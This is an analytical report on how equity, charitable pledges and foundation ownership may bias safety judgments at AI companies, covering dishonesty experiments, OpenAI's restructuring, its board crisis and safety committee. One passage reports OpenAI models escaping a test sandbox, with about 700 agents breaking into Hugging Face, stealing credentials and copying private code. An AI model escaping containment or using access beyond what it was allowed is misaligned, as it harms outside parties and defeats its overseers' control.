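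The argument is weaker in public, because outsiders often cannot tell what would raise the share price. Many suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Axios reports that when Jacob Coxon announced a resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, Coxon insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Financial interests can be hard to judge even when someone gives up money, as Coxon did. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, so a warning that hurt the whole industry would have cost Coxon money, but one that only drove customers from Anthropic to OpenAI could have been profitable.

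The larger problem is that owning shares makes a reassurance less credible. The public mostly needs to know whether to believe a company employee who says that a model is safe enough to release. If she owns $10 million in shares, she has a reason to say so whether or not it is true. Pledging the shares to charity might make her a little more credible, but only to listeners who think she cares less about the charity than about herself. The argument that owning shares adds credibility therefore holds for warnings but not for reassurances, so it is a poor reason for the people who approve releases to own shares.

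Thomas once considered giving up or donating all the equity so that at least one employee would be visibly free of this bias. Another commenter thought it mattered more for Carlsmith to do so, because his judgment might one day carry special weight. Thomas agreed the case was stronger for Carlsmith, but doubted doing so would make his thinking clearer.

### Do friends, status and workplace matter more?

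Thomas thought that other influences on a person's views were far larger than equity, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco, where many AI researchers live, could easily have ten times the effect. Thomas also mentioned the appeal of a stable, high-status job and the wish not to hurt people's feelings. Carlsmith had similar worries about joining a company that might be an echo chamber, and said he would try to stay in touch with people who held other views.

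This could well be true. Someone who spends every day with clever, likeable colleagues who think the next model is safe will find it hard to keep believing that it isn't. Critics of AI companies also have friends and reputations, which put similar pressure on them in the other direction. But nobody in the debate had measured these effects, so the factor of ten is a guess.

Even if the guess is right, equity could still be harmful. A commenter replied that people in these jobs should refuse equity and also have a plan for resisting the views of those around them. Selling shares is much easier than replacing one's friends, so it may still be more sensible to tackle the smaller bias first. The pressures also overlap in a company where about half the staff have pledged shares. An employee who argues for a long delay is asking her friends to accept less money for themselves and for causes they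 love, and she may find that harder than giving up her own money.

Thomas thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic's leaders were secretly pursuing profit, and more plausible that well-meaning leaders might hold biased beliefs or report things selectively in ways that "don't feel internally like deception". If leaders can do this without noticing, so can employees, which is another reason for caution when employees feel sure that their equity doesn't affect them.

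### Can more money for safety justify building faster?

Some people who worry about AI also believe that Anthropic's success makes the world safer. Carlsmith thought the company probably did more good than harm, though he was "less sure than I'd like to be". A leading company can set an example in testing for dangers, share credible evidence of them and support regulation. He believed these benefits outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the race to build more powerful AI. In his reply to Scholl, he added that people with concerns like his should probably be glad that some Anthropic staff had accepted equity, depending on how much they eventually gave and to whom.

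Someone who accepts this may conclude that the company should grow as fast as it can, so that more money reaches AI safety groups. Suppose building faster would raise the share price by 10% but add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The founders' pledge would gain $11.2 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the $1.1 billion would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.1 points to make up for the faster pace. If another company would have built an equally dangerous model at the same time anyway, the added risk would be smaller and the argument for growing fast would be stronger.

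To someone who believes that the money would do this much good, raising the share price would no longer seem to conflict with safety, because the gains would pay for safety work. A pause would look doubly bad to her, since Anthropic would lose influence and safety groups would lose funding. She could sincerely argue for speed at every decision, and each rise in the share price would strengthen her argument by making her pledge worth more.

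However, the money may arrive too late. Anthropic could release a riskier model within months, while the founders cannot give away all their shares until November 2027 and the recipients would need years to spend the proceeds well. One forum commenter observed that being a rich philanthropist is pointless if the world ends before the money is spent. The extra donations would also do less good than the first ones. If the founders gave a tenth of their present pledge to AI safety, the field would already receive $11.2 billion, and it would presumably fund its best projects before spending the next $1.1 billion.

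A pledge-holder also has strong reasons to want it to be true that money offsets risk, because then she would not have to choose between her safety work, her charities and her own wealth. She may be right, but the size of the risk and the good the money would do are both guesses, and a modest change in either could make a reckless decision seem to save lives. A colleague whose whole pledge would go to malaria nets would also want the price to rise, but she would at least have to admit that she was trading safety for something else.

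## Do people judge less fairly when a good cause stands to gain?

Someone who has promised shares to charity should be less tempted to judge unfairly if she cares less about the charity's money than her own and her employer doesn't match the gift. Some psychologists expect the opposite. Most people like to think of themselves as honest, which limits how much they will cheat for their own benefit. If somebody else gains too, they can tell themselves they are doing it for that person, which makes cheating easier.

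### Lying for strangers and charities

Wiltermuth (2011), in *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, asked 262 people online to unscramble nine words in order. They earned nothing for any word after the first one they failed to solve. The only answer to the third was "taguan", an obscure name for a flying squirrel. None of 30 people in a trial run had found it, so anyone who claimed to have solved it was almost certainly lying.

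Chua, Chang and Riambau (2022), in *Lying behavior when payoffs are shared with charity*, asked 524 people in Singapore to roll a die in private and paid more for higher reported numbers. Some people kept all the money, and others shared it with a charity they had chosen or gave it all to the charity. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but if everyone were honest, two-thirds should report a number from one to four. Only half of those who kept all the money reported one of those numbers, which implies about a quarter of the people who rolled one lied.

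| Who got the money | Wiltermuth: claimed the nearly impossible word | Chua and colleagues: estimated to have lied |
|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | 22% | 25% |
| Half each | 37% | 25% |
| A stranger (Wiltermuth) or charity (Chua) alone | 16% | 10% |

Wiltermuth's participants cheated more when they shared the money with a stranger, even though they themselves earned only half as much per word. They said they would rather have an extra dollar themselves than give it to a friend, so valuing other people's money more highly doesn't explain the extra cheating. In a later experiment with 223 people, Wiltermuth found that giving a stranger a third of the money raised cheating from 29% to 44%. When the stranger was supposedly prejudiced against racial minorities, the figure was 32%, though the difference between 44% and 32% could be due to chance. If people need a worthy recipient as an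 excuse to cheat, a charity should provide one.

Wiltermuth's result has not replicated consistently. Chua and colleagues found no extra lying when people shared with a charity. They suggest that a charity may seem more remote than another person, or that people exaggerate puzzle scores partly to look clever. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Klein and colleagues that found no increase in lying when people shared with strangers.

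Both experiments found the least lying among people who gained nothing themselves. In Singapore, the size of a person's share hardly mattered, with lying estimated at 21% among people who kept 90% of the money and 29% among those who kept 10%. Anthropic's founders, who plan to keep 20% of their shares, resemble the people who kept 10% more than those who kept nothing. But each group had only about 100 people, and the average roll in the charity-only group was significantly lower than the average in only two of the other four groups.

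The conclusion from an experiment like this can reverse depending on the comparison group. In *Drawing the line somewhere*, Lewis, Bardis and colleagues (2012) asked 94 students at the University of Bath to roll a die for Cancer Research UK, which received 10 pence per point. Of the students, 24.5% reported a six, against about 17% expected from a fair die, so the researchers estimated that 9% had lied. In an earlier experiment where people kept the money, the estimate was 2.5%, and Lewis and colleagues concluded that charity encourages dishonesty. But the earlier experiment also offered much larger prizes. In an experiment in Singapore, 24.5% also reported a six when a charity got everything, but 32% did when they kept the money.

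### When the gift is optional or costs nothing

The founders' pledge differs from these experiments because the founders can decide later whether to give. *Dishonesty and Charitable Behavior* (Cojoc and Stoian, 2012) tested a similar choice with 130 students at two Californian universities. The students rolled three dice up to 80 times, stopping when they reported three fives. Reporting them sooner gave a better chance of winning $25 instead of $10. About half the students knew from the start that they could later donate part of the prize to the American Red Cross. The others learned this only after they finished rolling.

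An honest player has about a 31% chance of rolling three fives within 80 attempts. Half of the students who did not know about the donation reported rolling them, compared with 62% of those who knew. Cojoc and Stoian estimated that 32% of the students who did not know and 50% of those who knew had cheated. The students who had known gave about $2 of a $10 prize to charity, while the others gave $4. This is worrying for a revocable pledge, because the prospect of giving may have made cheating easier even for people who then gave little. However, most of the differences in cheating were significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

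Anthropic's donation match works more like a free bonus for the charity. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar bonus with 144 people, mostly students in Budapest. Each person played 20 rounds with a partner that was secretly a computer, and could win money only when both reported the same roll. For half the players, a win also brought a small donation to a charity of their choice, at no cost to them.

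An honest player would match the partner about 3.3 times in 20 rounds on average. Players without the donation had a median of 3 matches, while those with it had a median of 4 or 5, depending on whether the computer played an honest or a dishonest partner. Mokos and colleagues registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to report only flattering results. But the donation had a statistically significant effect only when the partner was dishonest, and the two groups in that comparison had just 36 people each.

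Larger reviews do not settle the question. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments and found substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. As the research blog Data Colada points out, the review counted only lies that paid the liar, so someone who lied purely for a charity would count as honest. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed experiments in which 10,923 people could lie together for a group's benefit, and concluded that concern for others encourages such lies, while the wish to seem honest restrains them. Since 2021, journals have also retracted several well-known papers on dishonesty over evidence of false data, so surprising results in this field deserve extra caution until other researchers repeat them.

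### Does doing good make people less careful?

Charity could also affect judgment through moral licensing, in which someone who has done a good deed feels freer to do a bad one. A founder who has promised billions to charity might feel she has proved her good intentions and worry less about a risky release.

In a 2009 experiment, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked 46 students to write about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words. Those who used flattering words then gave an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $2.71 for neutral words and $5.30 for unflattering ones. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to replicate findings from Sachdeva's paper and failed each time. When they combined 91 studies of licensing in 2015, they found a fairly small average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for publication bias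 in 2019 and got estimates between roughly zero and 0.18. Licensing may therefore be real, but it is probably too weak to predict much about a particular founder.

Someone else's good deeds might also have this effect. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2021) describes a field experiment with more than 1,500 hired workers. Good works by the employer increased the number who shirked their main duties by 24%. The workers were doing real paid work, so the experiment is more realistic than a dice game. It is also relevant to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, because the company rather than its staff is the giver. But the workers cheated their employer, whereas an employee who played down a danger would be helping the company at the public's expense. A closer parallel would be a safety tester who skipped a tedious check because the company was doing so much good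 elsewhere.

*Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) found the opposite in a survey of full-time American workers. Respondents said they would be less willing to lie to an employer that did good works, apparently because they would feel worse about it. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than the behavior List and Momeni observed, but they suggest that a generous employer can make workers more loyal as well as more lax.

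### Bias that people do not notice

The people who lied about dice presumably knew they were lying, but someone who misjudges whether an AI model is safe may sincerely believe what she says. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described experiments on this kind of bias in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of students played a motorcyclist hurt in a Texas road accident and the driver he was suing for $100,000. Both read the same testimony, privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, and tried to agree on a settlement.

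The experimenters paid a bonus for accurate guesses, so participants had no reason to exaggerate, but the students playing the motorcyclist still guessed about $14,500 more on average than those playing the driver. In a later version, some pairs learned which side they were on only after reading the testimony. Of these pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew from the start. People seem to have read the evidence differently once they knew which answer would help them. An AI company employee who already holds shares knows, before reading a test report, which conclusion would raise the value of those shares.

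Warning people about the bias did not reduce it, because they expected to find it in their opponents rather than themselves. This is another reason not to rely on employees' assurances that equity does not sway them. Asking people instead to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

Babcock and Loewenstein found similar bias among experienced negotiators. They and a colleague asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own for setting pay. Average salaries were about 2.4% higher in the districts the union presidents chose than in those the board presidents chose, at a time when annual raises were typically below 5%. A union president might have gained personally from higher pay, but a school board president would not have kept the savings. People can apparently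 be biased in favour of a group they represent even when most of the money goes to others, and a founder may be similarly biased in favour of her charities.

People can also use uncertainty as an excuse. The economist Christine Exley reported in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016) that people treated risks to their own money and a charity's money similarly when the two did not compete. When they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, the risk that the charity would get nothing deterred them more. Exley's participants used risk to justify keeping money rather than giving it away, but a pledge-holder who wants a model released could use uncertainty in a similar way, by demanding strong proof that the model is dangerous and accepting weak proof that it is safe.

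### From dice games to executives

The students in Bath could raise at most 60 pence for charity, while Anthropic's founders have promised billions. Larger stakes do not necessarily produce more cheating. In the large online experiment in *High stakes*, a 500-fold increase in the prize barely changed how often people cheated, although Leib and colleagues found that groups lied more when the incentives were higher. But even after a 500-fold increase, a small prize is still far from a billion dollars, and no laboratory could afford to test such sums.

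People also become less generous with larger sums. For *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, researchers asked people how much of a lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. They promised a smaller fraction as the prize rose from 5 to 1,000, about a month's pay for people their age, but still promised roughly 20% of the largest prize. Experiments with small prizes may therefore overstate how much an ordinary employee would care about the charity's share of her life savings. They are less informative about a founder, who would still have billions after giving away most of her shares.

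Executives would probably tell fewer outright lies for charity than students do. Leib and colleagues found more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies, as did Gerlach and colleagues. Age may also matter. The chance of lying fell from about 47% at age 20 to 35% at age 60, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*. In many of these games, lying harms only the experimenter, who pays out a little too much, and Leib and colleagues found less lying when it hurt a third party. A false claim that a model is safe could hurt many people, and executives know that journalists, regulators and courts may examine it.

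This scrutiny is much less effective against sincere mistakes. A journalist may expose an executive who hides a bad test result, but it is harder to fault one who honestly reads an ambiguous result as reassuring. Public attention could even worsen the bias. Unlike a student who lies for charity in a private room, a founder who promises $16 billion may be admired so much that neither she nor her colleagues think to question her judgment.

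A better experiment would give professional safety reviewers the same ambiguous test results for an AI model and pay them for accuracy. Half would learn beforehand that a charity they support would gain if the model were released. If those reviewers judged the model safer than the others did, even though they had nothing to gain from its release themselves, giving away all of their shares would not be enough to remove the bias among a company's staff.

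## What happened when a charity controlled an AI company?

A charity has controlled OpenAI's business since 2019, and since 2025 it has also owned about a quarter of the shares. Its directors can stop the release of a dangerous model, but doing so could cost the charity billions of dollars. OpenAI's history is therefore better evidence of how people handle such a choice than a dice game is, although much of what its directors do is private.

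### From nonprofit to shareholder

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. It had no shareholders to enrich, but it had to rely on donors.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money for research. It capped the profits of investors and employees, with the first investors limited to 100 times what they put in. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary. The nonprofit's direct stake was only about 2%, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the company's plans. The charity would therefore have gained little from ordinary success, but a fortune if OpenAI became one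 of the most profitable companies in history.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and a separate nonprofit would fund work on health care, education and science. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, where the attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to protect their assets. After both attorneys general objected, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge.

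The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The profit caps ended, so every owner now gains in proportion to its shares.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
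|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more |
| Charity's power | Full control of the company | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the directors and can veto safety and security decisions |
| Can directors weigh shareholders' returns against the mission? | No | Yes | Yes, except on safety and security |

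Critics disagreed with OpenAI about whether the charity got a fair price for giving up the profits above the caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that the charity should have received more than half of the company. OpenAI points to the warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises far enough. Delaware hired its own financial adviser to study the terms, and California made its consent conditional on the terms being fair to the charity. But OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders cannot check whether the exchange was fair.

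### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision. Three were outsiders who owned no OpenAI shares, and the fourth was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist.

Over the next few days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares to outside investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman got his job back five days after losing it, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

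The nonprofit had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make engineers stay. If nearly all of them had left, the directors would have controlled an almost empty company. The employees also had a lot of money at stake. Someone who expected to sell $2 million of shares that winter could have lost it all if OpenAI had collapsed.

However, employees had other reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and the board told them very little about why it had dismissed him. Once most of their colleagues had signed, anyone who refused risked being left behind at a collapsing company. Some probably also believed that OpenAI would serve its mission better with Altman than without him. Over 90% of employees signed, so there is little variation to show whether those with more shares were more likely to sign.

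It is also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust rather than from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dismissal was partly about whether the board could oversee safety.

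The crisis is weak evidence about whether a charity that owns shares will go easy on the company, because the outside directors in 2023 had no shares and the charity's own direct stake was small. The directors were willing to risk the company's value, and they lost because other people's money, jobs and loyalties depended on the company. A board that tried to stop a release today would face employees with far more valuable shares, although those employees might accept a delay more readily than the loss of a popular leader.

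According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the crisis also set off the effort to restructure the company. That effort gave the charity a huge block of ordinary shares that it could lose, which it had not had in 2023.

### What the attorneys general required

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the new structure in return for a list of commitments. The most important is that the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. They must disregard "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

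Suppose a new model could help criminals break into hospitals, and a three-month delay to fix it would cost the company $5 billion. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $5 billion against the danger, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to. The rule also covers the charity's own gains, because the foundation is a stockholder. But a director might still reason that a delay would set back the mission of benefiting humanity by leaving the foundation less money for grants. The rule would be stronger if it expressly excluded this argument.

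The rule's effect also depends on which decisions count as safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also clash with the mission. A decision to start a large training run might be a safety decision or an ordinary business one, and OpenAI has not said publicly where it draws the line.

The Safety and Security Committee, a small group of the foundation's directors, can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may sit only on the foundation's board. He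 can attend the company's board meetings and see its papers but cannot vote.

The attorneys general also required that at least one director besides Kolter serve only the foundation by late October 2026. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that can vote on directors. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before approving a change of control or giving up any of its main powers. California can hire experts to review the plan at the foundation's expense. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court will settle any dispute.

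These terms are much firmer than a company's own safety policy, which it can rewrite. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, saw "silver linings" in the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. But the public depends on two elected officials to enforce the terms. California has its own interests, since its agreement also commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state and mentions the jobs and tax revenue the company brings.

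### How the charity gains from growth

OpenAI presents the link between the charity's wealth and the company's success as an advantage. It said in 2025 that as the company grows, "so will the nonprofit's resources". This would clearly benefit a charity that only gave money away, but it creates a conflict of interest for the foundation, which must also decide when the company should slow down.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If a safety decision lowered the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose nearly $20 billion on paper, about 20 times what it planned in March to spend over the following year.

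The loss might matter less than it sounds, because the foundation could lose 90% of its stake and still afford to spend $1 billion a year for almost two decades. A director who thinks about grants rather than the size of the endowment has little reason to fear a delay that costs 10%. But directors may well hope to spend far more one day, and people who run large institutions often take pride in how large those institutions are.

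The warrant adds a different incentive. It pays out if the share price is more than ten times its starting level after 15 years, and the foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that threshold. To reach it, the share price would have to grow about 17% a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion.

Suppose OpenAI's directors could choose between a cautious plan certain to raise the share price eightfold and a reckless one with equal chances of raising it sixteenfold or making the shares worthless. The foundation's ordinary shares would be worth the same on average under either plan. But the warrant would be worth nothing under the cautious plan and would pay out half the time under the reckless one, so it rewards risk-taking as well as growth.

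Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed when caution would serve the public better. A delay of a few months should make little difference to the share price 15 years away, unless a rival used the time to take a lasting lead. The payout also rises gradually above the target, so a small fall in the price would not cost the foundation tens of billions, whereas it could with Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. The warrant is probably a bigger problem for decisions about overall strategy than for any one release.

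Most of the people who must manage these incentives serve both the charity and the company. When the structure took effect, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Such a director might approve a plan to double the company's revenue, then have to decide for the charity whether the same plan was too dangerous. If she wanted to replace the company's directors for ignoring the mission, she would be replacing herself and her colleagues.

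OpenAI says that the overlap between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success moving together. The argument has some force, because directors who attend both sets of meetings know what the company is doing, and a separate board might learn of a danger too late or repeat the clash of 2023. But these are only reasons to give the charity's directors the company's information, which Kolter can receive without a vote on the company's board. Anthropic, by contrast, lets financially disinterested trustees choose most of its directors.

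In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined both OpenAI boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments with a possible stock market listing. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI serves more businesses. Both banks are OpenAI customers, so the two men have a business tie to the company whose conduct they must judge as directors of the charity, though this gives neither an obvious reason to want unsafe models.

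Either the foundation or a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove the company's directors, but shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. These other shareholders held 74% of the shares in October 2025. If each share carried one vote, removing a director without the foundation's support would have required the holders of about nine-tenths of those shares, including Microsoft, to agree. The foundation alone would then have chosen the replacement. Shareholders would therefore find it hard to take over the board, but a director who often put the mission ahead of profit might still fear losing her seat.

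### How the safety committee has used its powers

Some critics doubted that the charity would ever use its control. In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called that control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Kolter testified that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. It had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

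This is the best public evidence that the charity can restrain the company, because delays can cost money and the testimony was under oath. But Kolter did not give enough detail to judge how much the delays cost. Any company could easily accept a week's delay to a minor model, so a far better test would be a three-month delay to a flagship model while a competitor took the company's customers. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

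Two months later, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 AI agents took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

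The coalition believes OpenAI may have broken the mission-only rule. The incident is weak evidence of that, because engineers can misjudge a test without thinking about shareholders. It raises more doubt about whether the committee knew enough to do its job. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about earlier warning signs. The committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented the break-in, because the models were still in testing. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but someone would have to follow the work week by week for the committee to use it.

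The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. As of September, the foundation had no chief executive either. The California agreement requires the company to provide staff and services that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The directors could therefore demand a full-time safety staff, but most of them also sit on the board of the company that would have to provide it.

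Taylor may not see oversight as the foundation's main work. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". He may only have meant that the company's engineers do the technical work, which is true. But the attorneys general kept the committee inside the charity so that the company would not be the only judge of its own safety.

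In September 2026 the foundation made its strongest appointment so far when Paul Christiano joined its board and safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment met Delaware's requirement for a second foundation director who is not also a company director, about seven weeks before the deadline. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, counting from the eight that OpenAI listed in June.

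In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it "rises to the occasion". His appointment suggests that the board wanted more than reassurance. He also has a conflict of interest because he has a government job advising on testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

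The committee's hardest decision was probably whether to let OpenAI release Astra, the model that came out that month. The company had classed Astra's hacking abilities as "critical", its highest level of risk, and had slowed some training while it added safeguards. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to a Ukrainian report, Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). Allowing the release may have been right if the safeguards were good enough, but without the committee's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether its approval was careful or lenient.

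### What the foundation gives away

The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), a tax filing that The New York Times obtained puts the foundation's holdings at $167 billion at the end of the year. About $140.2 billion of that was equity, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares.

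The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, to more than 200 organisations. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

The $1 billion is about 0.5% of a $200 billion stake. A private foundation of that size would generally have to spend about $10 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. In October 2025 it also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for helping society withstand the risks of AI. It gave no timetable, and at $1 billion a year the commitment would take 25 years to fulfil.

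Slow spending is understandable in an organisation that hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's leaders expect AGI very soon, and Altman has spoken of having it internally by the end of 2026. If they are right, money for reducing AI's dangers is worth much more now than in 20 years.

The first large grants, $100 million announced in April, went to the life sciences, including work on Alzheimer's disease. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the resilience programme and describes its purpose in his post *Resilience in the age of AI*. The Japanese version, *AI 時代のレジリエンス*, says the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Zaremba knows the technology well, but the arrangement lets a co-founder of OpenAI help choose who gets paid to deal with the risks OpenAI creates.

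A charity can also serve its company by covering expenses the company would otherwise pay. In June 2026 OpenAI's foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, while Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies. If OpenAI would have given the same money itself, the foundation's grant helped OpenAI's shareholders rather than workers.

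The coalition raises a similar concern about OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the US government 5% of their shares. OpenAI has not said whether its 5% would come from the foundation's stake. If it did, the foundation could lose nearly a fifth of that stake, while Microsoft and the other shareholders would lose nothing.

### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes both companies as heading for enormous offerings. A listing would bring in shareholders who never agreed to put safety first, and directors would see investors' reaction to each delay in the daily share price.

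The foundation should be able to keep its power to appoint directors. That power comes from Class N stock, which only the foundation holds and only its board can decide to give up. However, the safety committee also relies on a contract that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a listing.

A listing could also give the foundation a way to reduce the conflict, because its power to appoint directors does not depend on ordinary shares. It could gradually sell its ordinary shares, invest the money elsewhere and keep its Class N stock. A safety delay would then no longer shrink its endowment. But the foundation would give up any later rise in OpenAI's share price, and it would have to deal with the warrant separately. Selling would also make it easier for other shareholders to gather the two-thirds vote needed to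 remove directors. A $200 billion stake would take years to sell, and during that time the directors would have another reason to want a high share price.

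## How have other companies owned by charitable foundations behaved?

The OpenAI Foundation has owned a large block of shares for just over a year, but some European charities have controlled big companies for generations. A foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since 1876, and others control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the German engineering group Bosch. Researchers have compared such companies with ordinary ones on profit, debt and survival, but have paid much less attention to whether the companies harm the public.

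### How a foundation comes to own a company

A company usually becomes foundation-owned when its founder gives a controlling block of shares to a foundation, often because no relative can or wants to take over. The founder cannot take the gift back. The foundation has no owners, and its charter typically requires the board both to look after the company and to spend the dividends on charity.

Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. They find these companies' success striking because the foundations' directors choose their own successors and earn no more when profits rise. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2025) reports that public authorities in much of Europe supervise such foundations and can remove directors who neglect a foundation's purpose, but do not second-guess business decisions.

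Eldar and Ørberg, two legal scholars, think that charities control companies for two reasons. Some want income for their grants, and they let the company pursue profit much as its competitors do. The charities that control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and IKEA belong to this group. Other charities want the business itself to serve a social purpose, and Eldar and Ørberg gave OpenAI as an example before its restructuring.

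### Patience or pressure for profit?

A charity might be an unusually cautious owner because it has no private shareholders demanding a quick return, and no rival can buy the company without the charity's consent. It could accept lower profits this year to avoid a disaster in ten years. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that customers who cannot judge a product's quality have more reason to trust a nonprofit seller, which gains less by lowering quality. Few customers can judge whether an AI model is safe, so the argument could apply to AI companies.

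But a charity might also press harder for profit because the money goes to a good cause. *The Performance of Danish Foundation-Owned Companies* (Børsting, Kühn and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment in which people bargained harder when the proceeds went to charity. A foundation that has grants to pay every year may also prefer dividends now to investments that pay off later.

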